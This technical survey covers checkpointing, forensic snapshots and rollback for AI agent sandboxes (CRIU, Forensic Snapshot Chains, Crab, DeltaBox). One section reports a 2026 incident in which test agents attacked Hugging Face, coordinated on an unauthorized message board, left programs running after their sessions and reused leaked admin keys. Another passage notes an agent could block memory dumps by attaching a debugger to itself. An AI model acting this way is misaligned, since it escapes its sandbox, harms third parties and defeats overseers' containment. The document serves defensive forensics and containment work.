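Stoyanov and colleagues, who develop checkpointctl, tested it on web applications they had themselves attacked. In one test, they compared two snapshots taken four seconds apart. The second had a new thread and a new connection. The thread's memory contained the attacker's database query, which checked whether the first character of the administrator's password was 7. Encrypting the connection wouldn't have hidden the query, because the application has to decrypt a request before handling it.

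The examiner can also restore the archive in an isolated environment and observe what the program does next. Kubernetes doesn't do this itself, so the examiner has to use a container runtime directly. Restoring is riskier with an agent because the harness would continue its loop, sending the conversation to the model and running the commands the model returns. If the examiner leaves the network open, there are two copies of the agent with working access tokens. Blocking the network prevents the harness from reaching a remote model, so only the background processes continue. Reading the archive first is safer and often sufficient.

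### Taking snapshots in sequence

A snapshot shows a single moment, so it often can't show what happened first. Stoyanov and colleagues built Forensic Snapshot Chains, a system that makes a full checkpoint and then, every few seconds, saves only the memory pages that have changed. Each snapshot includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering with any of them is detectable.

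In a test with an attack that left no files on disk, the system took 19 snapshots in 43 seconds. The researchers used them to recover the attacker's program, which had existed only in memory, and the address it had sent stolen data to.

Saving only the changes reduced each NGINX snapshot from 217 MB to 15 MB. The time NGINX spent frozen fell only from 1.27 to 1.19 seconds, because writing memory was a minor part of the freeze. At the researchers' example rate of one snapshot every three seconds, NGINX would be frozen for about 40 per cent of the time and the small web application for 8 per cent, although the researchers describe the overhead as minimal. An operator could accept either for a minute after an alert, but probably not all day.

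Even frequent snapshots can miss data. Srinivasan and Paramadilok compared a copy made in response to an alert with periodic snapshots taken every one or two seconds. Both methods recovered data that had been in memory since the program started. But only the copy made after the alert captured a connection to the attacker's server that was opened shortly before the container was due to be killed. It did so in all 200 trials, while none of the 2,284 periodic snapshots contained the connection. The periodic method was their own imitation of Forensic Snapshot Chains, so the result applies to the schedule, not the original software.

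Saving only changed pages also hides what happened between snapshots. Shaktawat (2026) points out in *Memory Tracking in forensic checkpointing* that Linux's page tracking was built for moving programs between machines, which requires only the correct final state. An examiner needs to know how the program reached that state. If an agent loads a password into memory and overwrites it before the next snapshot, the kernel marks the page as changed, but the snapshot does not contain the password.

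### What an agent's image contains

The two studies examined web applications and small test programs, not AI agents. But an agent's harness and tools are ordinary processes, so the same kinds of evidence should be in a checkpoint of the shop agent:

| Evidence | Where to find it | When it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | The harness's memory | The harness runs outside the container |
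| Tool output | The harness's memory, pipes, changed files | Programs have discarded it and reused the memory |
| Open connections | Socket records, with addresses and unread data | The connection closed before the dump |
| Child processes | The process tree, with command lines | The process ended before the dump |
| Deleted files | CRIU's image files, if a process still had the file open | Every process had closed the file |
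| Passwords, tokens and keys | Memory, environment variables, settings files | A proxy outside the container holds them |

The harness may have several copies of the conversation in memory, left over from earlier requests to the model. Programs often keep memory they no longer need without erasing it, and CRIU saves those pages too. An examiner may therefore find text that the harness has since removed, for example to shorten a long conversation. The harness can overwrite that memory at any time, so the text may not survive until the checkpoint.

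If CRIU refuses to dump an agent's processes, that can also prevent an examination of their memory. An agent could cause a refusal accidentally by keeping a large deleted file open, or deliberately by attaching a debugger to one of its own processes. An administrator relying on these checkpoints should raise CRIU's limit for deleted files in advance or run the agent in a microVM.

The archive is a security risk. According to Kubernetes, everything in the container's memory ends up on the disk, including private data and possibly encryption keys. The runtime should make the archive readable only by the machine's administrator, but this protection no longer applies once the archive is copied to another machine. Stoyanov and colleagues note that existing tools leave encryption to the user. If the shop agent's archive contains the payment company's access token, anyone who can read the archive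 can create discount codes. The operator should cancel such tokens as soon as the agent is stopped.

### What is missing from the image

When an agent calls a remote model, the checkpoint image contains none of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They exist briefly on the provider's GPUs. Someone with the model's weights and the complete text could recompute them, but an agent's operator usually has neither.

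The text may be incomplete because some providers don't return all the model's reasoning, or return it only in encrypted form, as with some items in a Codex conversation. The image of the shop agent might then contain the command that sent the customer records, but not the reasoning that led to it.

Access to that reasoning can depend on the developer's cooperation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behavior for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, where the company gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw reasoning. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI limited them to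 thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning in the published report. An outside examiner with only images of the sandboxes would have had much less evidence.

### What a freeze does not stop

Freezing a container stops only the processes inside it. If the shop agent has already asked the payment company for a discount code, the company will still create it. If the harness has sent a request to the model, the provider's server will usually finish the reply and charge for it. Cloud servers the agent rented and jobs it scheduled on other machines also keep running.

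Other agents keep running too, and they can use whatever the frozen one left behind. The agents in the July incident had an unauthorized message board in a shared service. Wijk and colleagues note that when a container reset returned an agent to an earlier state, the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. Some agents also set up programs to send information to the others after their own runs ended.

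To contain an agent, the operator therefore also has to act outside its sandbox, by canceling its credentials, blocking its network access and checking every shared service it could write to. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, agents in a separate test regained administrator access on July 19 using keys they found in a shared service, where earlier agents had left them. Freezing the earlier agents wouldn't have prevented this.

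### Time to halt

The time it takes to halt an agent has three parts:

$$T_{\text{halt}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{freeze}}$$

$T_{\text{detect}}$ runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first alert, $T_{\text{decide}}$ from the alert to the order to stop, and $T_{\text{freeze}}$ from the order until the processes stop. Checkpointing tools affect only $T_{\text{freeze}}$. In the experiments by Stoyanov and colleagues, CRIU halted a container's processes in under 9 milliseconds. The longer times given earlier are mostly for copying, which happens after the processes have stopped.

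The Hugging Face incident shows how large the other two parts can be. These are the main dates, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert reports unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | Responders take a compromised server offline and preserve its storage. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
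| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers. |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the remaining uses of the main model involved and its relatives. |

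The agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal systems at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI began stopping its tests about eight and a half days later, so a faster freeze would have made no practical difference. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert on July 19. That alert was about later activity inside OpenAI, and responders didn't connect it to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

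OpenAI's shutdown didn't end the attack either. Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, and many of the agents' runs had already ended early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine.

The problem in June was OpenAI's decision not to stop the test after it had an alert. Stopping it might not have prevented the attack, since the agents that carried it out started on or after July 7. But a closer look at the first alert could have delayed the return to testing. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

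OpenAI has since set time limits. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour would have been far better than eight days, but still long compared with how quickly the agents worked. On July 11 they shared Hugging Face's internal credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first getting into its systems. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before that. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

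The number of agents made the decision harder. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Tens of thousands of agents were running in the same set of tests. Finding the right 1,200 in time is much harder than storing their memory images, which would take up about 220 GB at the 185 MB that a coding agent used between commands in the study described earlier. Responders may therefore have to stop every agent of a certain kind, and OpenAI is developing a tool for this.

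OpenAI's report doesn't mention memory snapshots of the agents. It uses "checkpoint" to mean saved model weights, and the preserved storage from July 5 came from a server that the agents had compromised. Wijk and colleagues name the message board and the transcripts as their main sources. Snapshots made when responders began stopping tests on July 19 would probably have missed most of the attacking agents, because their runs had ended a week earlier. OpenAI would have needed to make snapshots routinely, before anyone knew about the attack, to capture those agents' memory.

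## Crab: choosing which turns to checkpoint

Operators need to checkpoint agents routinely if they want memory images from before an incident or want agents to survive crashes. When many agents share a machine, their checkpoints compete for the same disks. Crab, a research system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reduces this load by finding out what each turn changed and saving only that.

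### What a crashed agent needs back

Wu and colleagues first measured how well agents recover with less than a full checkpoint. They used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents. An agent had already solved all 50 without a crash. They then crashed each run once at a random point, restored part of its state and let it continue. They did this with the recorded model replies and again with a live model.

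| State restored | Solved with recorded replies | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| None (restarted from the beginning) | 100% | 100% |

Restarting always worked, but it increased the median solving time by a factor of 1.81 with recorded replies and 1.55 with a live model.

A live model can react when something is missing, for example by reinstalling a package. This probably explains why it solved 14 of the 50 tasks when only the conversation was restored, compared with 3 in the replay. When the files were restored too, the live model solved fewer tasks than the replay, 17 compared with 24. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed missing processes and made things worse by trying to repair them. The difference is only seven tasks, so part of it could be chance.

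Restoring process memory doesn't help much if the agent's terminal session is lost. Many agents run a series of commands in one shell, and later commands depend on its current directory, its variables and the terminal attached to it. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, compared several ways of restoring agents on Terminal-Bench. A setup that restored files and process memory but not the full terminal session did worse than one that restored only files. DAPLab attributes this to slower checkpoints and to the missing session, which confused the agent.

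### The cost of saving everything

The obvious alternative, saving all files and processes after every turn, is slow mainly because of process memory, especially when several sandboxes save it at once. On a machine with fast local disks, 16 simultaneous CRIU dumps of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 dumps of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. Wu and colleagues saved files with ZFS, a copy-on-write file system, whose snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds.

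The dumps share the machine's write speed $w$, so $N$ simultaneous dumps of size $M$ take roughly

$$T \approx \frac{N \times M}{w}$$

In the largest test, $w$ works out at about 1.4 GB per second for the whole machine. The median Terminal-Bench turn lasted 3.34 seconds, and Wu and colleagues calculate that 100 sandboxes would typically request 17 checkpoints per second. At that rate, the machine could write about 80 MB per checkpoint, less than half of the 185 MB that a coding agent used between commands in the study described earlier. If every checkpoint had to write 185 MB, the queue would keep growing.

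An operator can make fewer checkpoints by saving at fixed intervals. UK AISI's Inspect, for example, can save every three turns, but a crash may then lose two turns of important work, or a checkpoint may follow three turns that changed nothing. DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues developed at about the same time as Crab, instead reduces the resources each checkpoint needs.

### Finding out what a turn changed

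A tool's name reveals little about its effects. In the Terminal-Bench recordings, 60 per cent of tool calls were shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` might print a number, rewrite a hundred files or start a server. The text of the command rarely helps either, since only 5.3 per cent of the 12,483 shell commands contained a symbol that redirects input or output, and only 1 per cent explicitly started something in the background.

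Crab therefore observes the effects. It routes all traffic between the harness and the model through a proxy. When the harness sends its next request to the model, the previous tool calls have finished, so the proxy treats the request as the end of the turn. This requires no change to the harness.

Crab then checks a monitor built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when certain events occur. The monitor records when a program in the sandbox creates, deletes, renames or writes to a file. Crab also checks whether processes have started or ended since the last checkpoint, and uses the kernel's soft-dirty marks to see whether those still running have changed their memory.

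Only net changes count. A shell starts a short-lived process for most commands, so if Crab counted every new process, it would have to save almost every turn. It ignores a process that has already ended, unless the process left something behind. The result is one of four decisions: save nothing, files, processes or both. For the online shop, they would probably be:

| Turn | Change inside the sandbox | Crab saves |
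|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads `discount.py` | None | Nothing |
| 2. Edits `discount.py` | One file | Files |
| 3. Starts the test server | A new process and its log | Both |
| 4. Creates a discount code at the payment company | None | Nothing |
| 5. Places a trial order | The server's memory and log | Both |

Crab saves nothing for turn four because the sandbox hasn't changed, even though this turn has the most lasting effect in the task. Skipping it is correct for crash recovery, since the checkpoint from turn three still matches the sandbox, but it doesn't mean the turn was harmless.

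To test the monitor, Wu and colleagues labeled 2,063 turns by hand. It found all 99 turns that changed processes and all 575 that changed files. It also reported file changes in 34 turns that had none, which only leads to a few unnecessary file snapshots. A missed change would be more serious, because Crab would restore the wrong state. With only 99 process changes in the sample, the true miss rate for those changes could be as high as about 3 per cent. Programs can also change a file through a memory mapping, without asking the kernel to write, and the researchers don't list this among the operations the monitor records.

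### Saving while the model replies

The proxy forwards the harness's request to the model immediately, and Crab makes the checkpoint while the model is working on its reply. If the reply arrives first, the proxy holds it until the checkpoint is complete, so the agent can't begin a turn before Crab has saved the previous one. The extra wait for the agent is

$$T_{\text{wait}} = \max(0,\ T_{\text{checkpoint}} - T_{\text{reply}})$$

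The model's median reply took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds, depending on the agent. Half of the checkpoints finished within 0.1 seconds and 95 per cent within 0.7 seconds, so agents usually didn't have to wait for them. If a reply arrives before the checkpoint finishes, Crab moves that agent's checkpoint ahead of those of agents still waiting for the model.

With 64 sandboxes on the machine, 95 per cent of tasks spent at most 0.44 per cent of their time waiting for checkpoints, rising to 3.65 per cent with 96 sandboxes. Faster models would leave less time to finish checkpoints while the agent waits for a reply. When Wu and colleagues shortened the replies to between a fifth and three fifths of their recorded length, waits became noticeable, although prioritizing urgent checkpoints reduced the median wait by up to 41.6 per cent.

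The checkpoint is hidden only from the harness. If a user is trying out the shop's test server while the model replies, CRIU still freezes the server during the dump.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the time the model takes to reply, but saves after every tool call. It combines ZFS snapshots with CRIU dumps of only the memory that has changed, and keeps the sandbox frozen until it has captured both. In replays of recorded tasks, this added 1 per cent to the running time of system administration tasks and less than 3 per cent to that of software build tasks. Full snapshots added 20 and 59 per cent respectively.

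CRIU normally saves all of a process's memory at the first checkpoint after a rollback, instead of only what changed. This is because restoring the process writes every page, which marks them all as changed. CRIU also rejects the older checkpoint as a starting point because the restored process has a later start time. Planarian clears the marks before the process resumes and corrects the recorded time. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first checkpoint after a rollback 11 times faster.

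### Pairing processes with files

Since Crab often saves only files or only processes, a single save may not be enough to restore the sandbox. Crab therefore keeps a list of pairs, each combining the latest process image $P$ with the latest file snapshot $F$. The numbers show the turn in which Crab saved each part:

| Turn | What changed | Newly saved | Pair to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | $P_0$, $F_0$ | $(P_0, F_0)$ |
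| 1 | Files | $F_1$ | $(P_0, F_1)$ |
| 2 | Nothing | None | $(P_0, F_1)$ |
| 3 | Processes | $P_3$ | $(P_3, F_1)$ |
| 4 | Files | $F_4$ | $(P_3, F_4)$ |

The pair $(P_3, F_4)$ is consistent even though its parts come from different turns. No process changed in turn four, so an image made then would have been the same as $P_3$. Crab adds a pair to the list only after it has fully saved both parts, so if the machine fails during a dump, the previous pair remains the newest.

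### Restoring a harness that is behind its files

This reasoning doesn't apply to a harness inside the sandbox, because its memory changes every turn as the conversation grows. If Crab treated the harness like other processes, it would need a process dump after almost every turn. Crab therefore ignores the harness when it checks for changes, so a restored harness can be several turns behind the files.

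In an example from Wu and colleagues, the agent writes "a" to a file called `foo` in an early turn and appends "b" in turn three, so the file contains "ab". The sandbox then crashes. Crab's newest pair has the process image from turn two and the files from turn three. The restored harness has no record of turn three and would append "b" again, leaving "abb".

To prevent this, the proxy logs all requests and replies. When the restored harness repeats an old request, the proxy uses the log to answer instead of contacting the model. Wu and colleagues call this fast-forwarding. The proxy sends a synthetic reply that moves the harness past turn three without repeating the action, so the file stays at "ab". A copy of the old reply would make the harness run its tool call a second time.

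If the sandbox crashes, a harness running outside it keeps its place in the conversation but may be waiting for the result of a command that the crash interrupted. Crab restores the sandbox and runs the command again, hiding the crash from the harness. Rerunning the command is safe if it affected only the sandbox, but could repeat any effects it had elsewhere.

### Recovery and running time in the main evaluation

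All runs in the main evaluation used recorded replies. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code and iFlow CLI, another coding agent, inside the sandbox on Terminal-Bench. They also tested SWE-agent outside the sandbox on SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in software projects. For each agent, they chose 100 tasks that it could solve without a crash, then crashed each run once at a random point.

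| State restored | Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turns with nothing saved by Crab | 87% | 70% | 75% |

Restoring files was enough on SWE-bench because that benchmark grades only the corrected code. Terminal-Bench also checks the state of the sandbox, such as whether a server is running.

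The agents could already solve these tasks, so 100 per cent means that no crash stopped them from solving one, and it isn't an estimate of how many new tasks they would complete. The low figures for restoring only the conversation probably understate how well live agents would do, since a live model did much better than recorded replies in the first experiment. That experiment didn't include Crab, so Crab has no matching live result.

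Crab's advantage in speed depends on how many sandboxes share the machine, which had 128 processor cores. These are the median times for Claude Code's tasks, in seconds:

| Sandboxes | No crash, no checkpoints | Crab, one crash | Full checkpoint every turn, one crash | Restart after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
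| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

With Crab, all three agents finished within 1.9 per cent of the time they took without crashes or checkpoints. With 16 sandboxes, full checkpoints after every turn were just as fast as Crab, so an operator running a few agents on a large machine gains little from choosing which turns to checkpoint. With 64 or more, full checkpoints after every turn took longer than restarting crashed tasks from the beginning.

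The simulated crashes stopped only the sandbox. If the whole machine fails, checkpoints on its own disks may be lost. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues used network storage and gave each sandbox 60 seconds' warning before its server disappeared, as a cloud provider might. Saving and restoring a sandbox took a median of 0.71 seconds in total. Moving a sandbox up to five times per task increased the median time by at most about 3 per cent.

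Crab can also use checkpoints to try actions early. A small, fast model predicts the next action, and Crab runs it in a copy of the sandbox while the main model is still working. If the main model chooses the same action, Crab keeps the copy. With a simulated small model that was right about half the time, the median SWE-bench task took 206 seconds instead of 224. Running actions early is suitable only for actions that stay inside the sandbox.

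Daytona, which provides sandboxes for agents, says its research projects are adapting Crab's method. Its post repeats the paper's figures and adds no new measurements.

### Rolling back after a mistake

After a crash, the operator wants to restore the newest checkpoint and have the harness catch up with it. To undo a mistake, the operator has to choose an older checkpoint and keep the proxy from fast-forwarding past it. Crab keeps the older pairs, but the main evaluation tested only crashes.

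Agents often notice their own mistakes, so Wu and colleagues also considered giving them rollback as a tool. They examined two successful runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had spent much of its time cleaning up. In one, the model was starting a virtual machine when a process it couldn't kill blocked a network port for about three minutes. They estimated that replacing each recorded cleanup with a one-second rollback would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307. In the other run, which involved sorting documents, rollback would have saved 36 per cent of the tokens but only 3 per cent of the time.

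These estimates assume that the agent would have asked for a rollback at the right moment, chosen the right checkpoint and then continued exactly as before. Tests with live agents are more informative. Guo and colleagues let an agent roll back in three simple video games whenever it lost a round. Within 100 steps it scored 15 times as much in Mario and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Part of the gain may come from the pauses, because an agent whose game was saved after every step also scored higher, even though it couldn't roll back.

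In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested live agents on practical computer tasks. Their system restores the conversation and the workspace files but not processes, and adds the agent's notes on the failed attempt. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent, which is only four more tasks out of 89. The gain could be partly luck, because repeated runs on another benchmark often ended differently.

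The improvement was much larger on that other benchmark, which the researchers built themselves from 82 long engineering tasks. A checking program told the agent after each failed submission which requirement it had missed first, so the agent didn't have to discover the failure alone. The researchers also tested incomplete versions of their system:

| What the agent got back | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
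| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Files, conversation and notes | 87.8% |
| Files and notes, conversation not rewound | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, no notes | 51.2% |
| Conversation and notes, files not restored | 43.9% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files was worse than never rewinding. It left the agent with a conversation that no longer matched its files. Without notes, the agent could repeat the mistake it had just undone.

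*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to roll back to a reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions. The agent can only request a rollback and give a reason. The reviewer can refuse, or order a rollback that the agent didn't request. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 solved 76.8 per cent of tasks with this system and 67.9 per cent without it, using about one rollback per task. When the system kept no lessons from failed attempts, it solved 69.4 per cent. An older method that rolled back about three times per task solved only 53.5 per cent, so frequent rollbacks can lower the success rate.

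Rollback tools can multiply external effects. The shop agent, for example, may create another discount code on every attempt. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues list Crab among the systems whose checkpoints don't undo such effects, and AgentRewind doesn't undo them either. A note that survives the rollback could at least contain the existing code's number, so that the agent reuses it. Planarian reverses supported database changes during a rollback, using a proxy that records how to undo each one and rejects requests that it couldn't undo.

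## DeltaBox: rollback in milliseconds

Crab saves work by not checkpointing turns that changed nothing. DeltaBox, built by Dong and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, makes checkpoints lightweight enough to take at every step. It can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint in about 2 milliseconds, and is meant for programs that automatically roll agents back thousands of times.

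### Search and training

One such program is a tree search, which could explore several possible fixes for the shop's discount bug. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program keeps a tree in which each node is a state of the sandbox. It picks a promising node, restores the sandbox to that state, has the model propose an action, runs the action and scores the result. It then updates the scores of the nodes that led there and picks again, often in a different part of the tree.

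When agents only answered questions in text, the search program could go back with almost no work by cutting off the conversation at an earlier point. Once an agent has deleted files or installed packages, the search program has to restore the sandbox as well. A hundred searches would need about 2,800 restores, based on the average of 27.8 per search given earlier.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its attempts score, needs even more. Each training step starts tens or hundreds of attempts from the same prepared sandbox. At 64 attempts per step, a thousand steps need 64,000 sandbox copies.

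A search program could instead repeat the agent's actions from the beginning up to the chosen point. This takes longer the deeper the point is in the tree. It may also lead to a different state, because the model and the tools can respond differently the second time.

DeltaBox takes advantage of how little changes between checkpoints. Dong and colleagues found that a step changed on average 12.2 per cent of the process's memory and about 0.005 per cent of the file state. For an agent with 50 MB of memory and 1 GB of files, that is about 6 MB of memory and 50 KB of files. DeltaBox therefore copies very little at the checkpoint and mostly copies data later, when the agent is about to change it.

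### Files: freezing a layer

DeltaBox's file system, DeltaFS, extends OverlayFS, a Linux file system that stacks several directories and presents them as one. Only the top layer is writable. If a program changes a file from a lower layer, OverlayFS first copies the file to the top layer, where the copy hides the original.

To make a checkpoint, DeltaFS makes the top layer read-only and puts an empty writable layer above it. To roll back, it switches to the layers that belonged to the earlier checkpoint. For the shop, the layers might change like this:

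| Event | Writable layer | Read-only layers, newest first |
|---|---|---|
| The search begins | Layer 1 | Original files |
| Checkpoint A | Layer 2 | Layer 1, original files |
| The agent edits `discount.py` | Layer 2, with the edited file | Layer 1, original files |
| Checkpoint B | Layer 3 | Layer 2, layer 1, original files |
| Rollback to A | Layer 4 | Layer 1, original files |

After the rollback, the agent sees the old `discount.py` again. Layer 2 is still on the disk, so the search program can return to checkpoint B later.

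Standard OverlayFS can't do this while the agent is working. It fixes the list of layers when the operator mounts the file system (attaches it to the directory tree). Changing the list requires unmounting the file system. That takes tens of milliseconds, and every program must close its files first. DeltaFS adds a kernel command that replaces the list in one step without unmounting.

Writing to a file that was opened before a checkpoint could alter the checkpoint. If the test server already had its log open, for example, its file descriptor still refers to the log in the layer that DeltaFS has just frozen. To protect the checkpoint, DeltaFS numbers the checkpoints and records which number was current when it last looked up each file. It repeats the lookup only when a program writes to a file with an outdated number. DeltaFS then searches the new layers and, if necessary, copies the file to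 the writable one.

DeltaBox stores the layers on XFS, a file system in which two files can share the same disk blocks, to avoid copying a whole file's data for a one-line edit. A copied file at first shares all its blocks with the original, and XFS allocates new 4 KB blocks only for the parts that change. In tests with real edits by agents to files of 128 to 256 KB, the data written to disk per edit fell from 315 KB to 141 KB, mainly because of this sharing.

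### Processes: keeping a stopped copy

DeltaBox checkpoints memory by forking the agent's process. The original stops and stays in memory as a template, and the copy carries on as the agent. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current agent and forks the template again. The template stays stopped at the checkpoint, so DeltaBox can fork it any number of times.

Forking is fast because the two processes share their memory copy-on-write. The kernel copies only the page table, the list of where each page is stored. An agent with 50 MB of memory has about 12,200 pages, and at 8 bytes per entry the table is about 100 KB. The fork time still grows with the agent's memory, but much more slowly than the time to copy that memory would.

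While it exists, each template keeps in memory the old version of every page that the agent has since changed, or about 6 MB per step in the 50 MB example. DeltaBox limits the number of templates and deletes the least recently used one when it reaches the limit. It can still restore that checkpoint because CRIU also saves the process's changed memory pages in the background at each checkpoint. In that case, CRIU restores the process lazily, and DeltaBox keeps the result as a new template.

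DeltaBox writes these dumps to tmpfs, a file system that the kernel keeps in memory. Dong and colleagues describe the dumps as durable. The dumps do outlast the agent's process and its templates, but they would not survive a power cut unless something else copied them to a disk.

A fork also postpones some of the work of a rollback. The first time the restored agent writes to a shared page, it waits several microseconds while the kernel copies the page. If it wrote to all 12,200 pages and each copy took 3 microseconds, the waits would add up to about 37 milliseconds. In DeltaBox, a helper thread outside the agent reads one byte from each page and writes the same byte back, which makes the kernel copy the page early. In 50 replayed rollbacks, the helper did most of this copying during pauses as long as agents normally wait for the model.

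As described, the helper's method has a small risk of undoing a change the restored agent makes. The agent runs at the same time as the helper, so it could change a byte after the helper has read it and before the helper writes the old value back. This is unlikely while the agent is waiting for the model, but a safe implementation would need to rule it out.

### Why the agent has to be at rest

DeltaBox lets the agent's main loop control when the fork happens, whereas an outside program can freeze a process at any instant. DeltaBox sends a fork request through a named pipe, and the loop reads it between actions, when no system call is in progress and no file is half written. Because the agent changes nothing at that moment, its memory matches the files that DeltaFS has just frozen.

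An idle main loop isn't enough to make fork safe if the program has other threads, because fork copies only the thread that calls it. If another thread has locked a list while adding an entry, the list stays locked in the copy, but the thread that would unlock it doesn't exist. The agent then hangs forever when it next tries to use the list. CRIU's dumps include every thread, so they are the safer way to restore a program that can't shut down its other threads.

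For DeltaBox to work, the agent's main loop must handle fork requests, and its program can't use ordinary libraries that start their own threads. Dong and colleagues nevertheless list transparency to the agent as one of their goals. Crab's proxy, by comparison, works with an unmodified harness.

Fork also copies only one process. The shop's test server is a separate process, so a fork of the agent doesn't include it. The server would need its own template or a CRIU dump of the whole process tree. The DeltaBox tests used repair tasks from SWE-bench, which grades only the corrected code, so they were unlikely to reveal a server in the wrong state.

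### A separate process for the model connection

The standard Python libraries for calling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models break the rule about threads by starting background threads, and they also keep network connections open for reuse. If an agent forked with these libraries in its memory, the template and every copy made from it would have a descriptor for the same connection, but each would keep a separate record of what had been sent.

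DeltaBox handles connections to the model provider through a separate proxy process in the same sandbox. The agent writes its request to a shared directory and notifies the proxy through a named pipe. The proxy sends the request to the provider and stores the reply. DeltaBox neither forks nor dumps the proxy, so the proxy can keep receiving a reply while the agent is stopped. A restored agent inherits the pipes from its template, so it doesn't have to reconnect.

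This allows checkpointing while the agent waits for the model. As with the proxies described earlier, a rollback can leave it holding a reply from the abandoned attempt.

### One checkpoint and one rollback

Suppose the agent has just read `discount.py` and asks the model for a fix. The checkpoint then goes through all the parts:

1. The agent hands its request to the proxy, which sends it to the model.
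2. A controller on the host, which keeps a record of the search tree, tells a small program in the microVM to make a checkpoint.
3. DeltaFS freezes the writable layer and adds an empty one.
4. The agent's process forks. The original stops as the template, and the copy waits for the model's reply.
5. CRIU writes its dump in the background.
6. The controller records the list of layers, the template's process number and the location of the dump.

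If CRIU can't complete the dump, DeltaBox reverses the layer switch and reports an error, so the search program never has a checkpoint that contains the filesystem but not the process state.

The model's first fix turns out to be wrong, so the search program triggers a rollback. The program in the microVM kills the agent's process, and DeltaFS switches back to the checkpoint's layers. The template forks only after this switch, so the new process can't read a file from the abandoned attempt. The agent continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, and the search can try a different fix.

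DeltaBox uses the same steps to clean up after tests. It makes a checkpoint before a test run, lets the tests finish, always rolls back, and then gives the agent the results. The rollback removes temporary files and caches from the tests.

### Measured times

Dong and colleagues ran DeltaBox in Firecracker microVMs with a modified Linux 6.8 kernel. They used the same 96-core server and recorded SWE-bench searches as in their tests of E2B, CubeSandbox, Firecracker and CRIU. The conference version of their paper, from November 2026, gives these average times in milliseconds:

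| Work | Checkpoint | Rollback from a template | Rollback from a dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching file layers | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Forking | 8.87 | 1.34 | None |
| CRIU | In the background | None | 8.72 |
| Total, with smaller steps | 10.83 | 1.86 | 9.29 |

(The first preprint gave 14 milliseconds for a checkpoint and 5 for a rollback. The newer figures replace these.)

The 10.83 milliseconds don't delay the agent, since a model usually takes seconds to reply. The rollback does delay it, but E2B's average restore of 425 milliseconds took more than 200 times as long. Part of that gap exists because E2B restores a whole virtual machine, including its kernel, while DeltaBox restores one cooperative process and its files.

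The searches themselves sped up much less than the rollbacks. Saving and restoring state took 39 to 51 per cent of the running time with existing systems and 1 to 2 per cent with DeltaBox. If $p$ is this share and the rest of the work takes as long as before, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{DeltaBox}}}{T_{\text{existing}}} = \frac{1 - p_{\text{existing}}}{1 - p_{\text{DeltaBox}}}$$

which gives $0.61/0.99 \approx 0.62$ at one end of the range and $0.49/0.98 = 0.50$ at the other. A search therefore finishes in half to five eighths of the time. Even an instant rollback could hardly improve on this, because model replies and tool calls now take up nearly all the time.

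For training, Dong and colleagues timed how long each system took to make up to 64 copies of a program with 64 MiB of data in memory. Separately, they timed text generation and training for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on four GPUs. They then calculated what share of the time the GPUs would be busy:

$$\text{share busy} = \frac{T_{\text{generate}} + T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{generate}} + T_{\text{train}}}$$

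If generation and training took 30 seconds and preparing the sandboxes took 10, the GPUs would be busy 75 per cent of the time. This estimate applies to training programs that wait for all their sandboxes before they start, and it was not measured on a complete training run.

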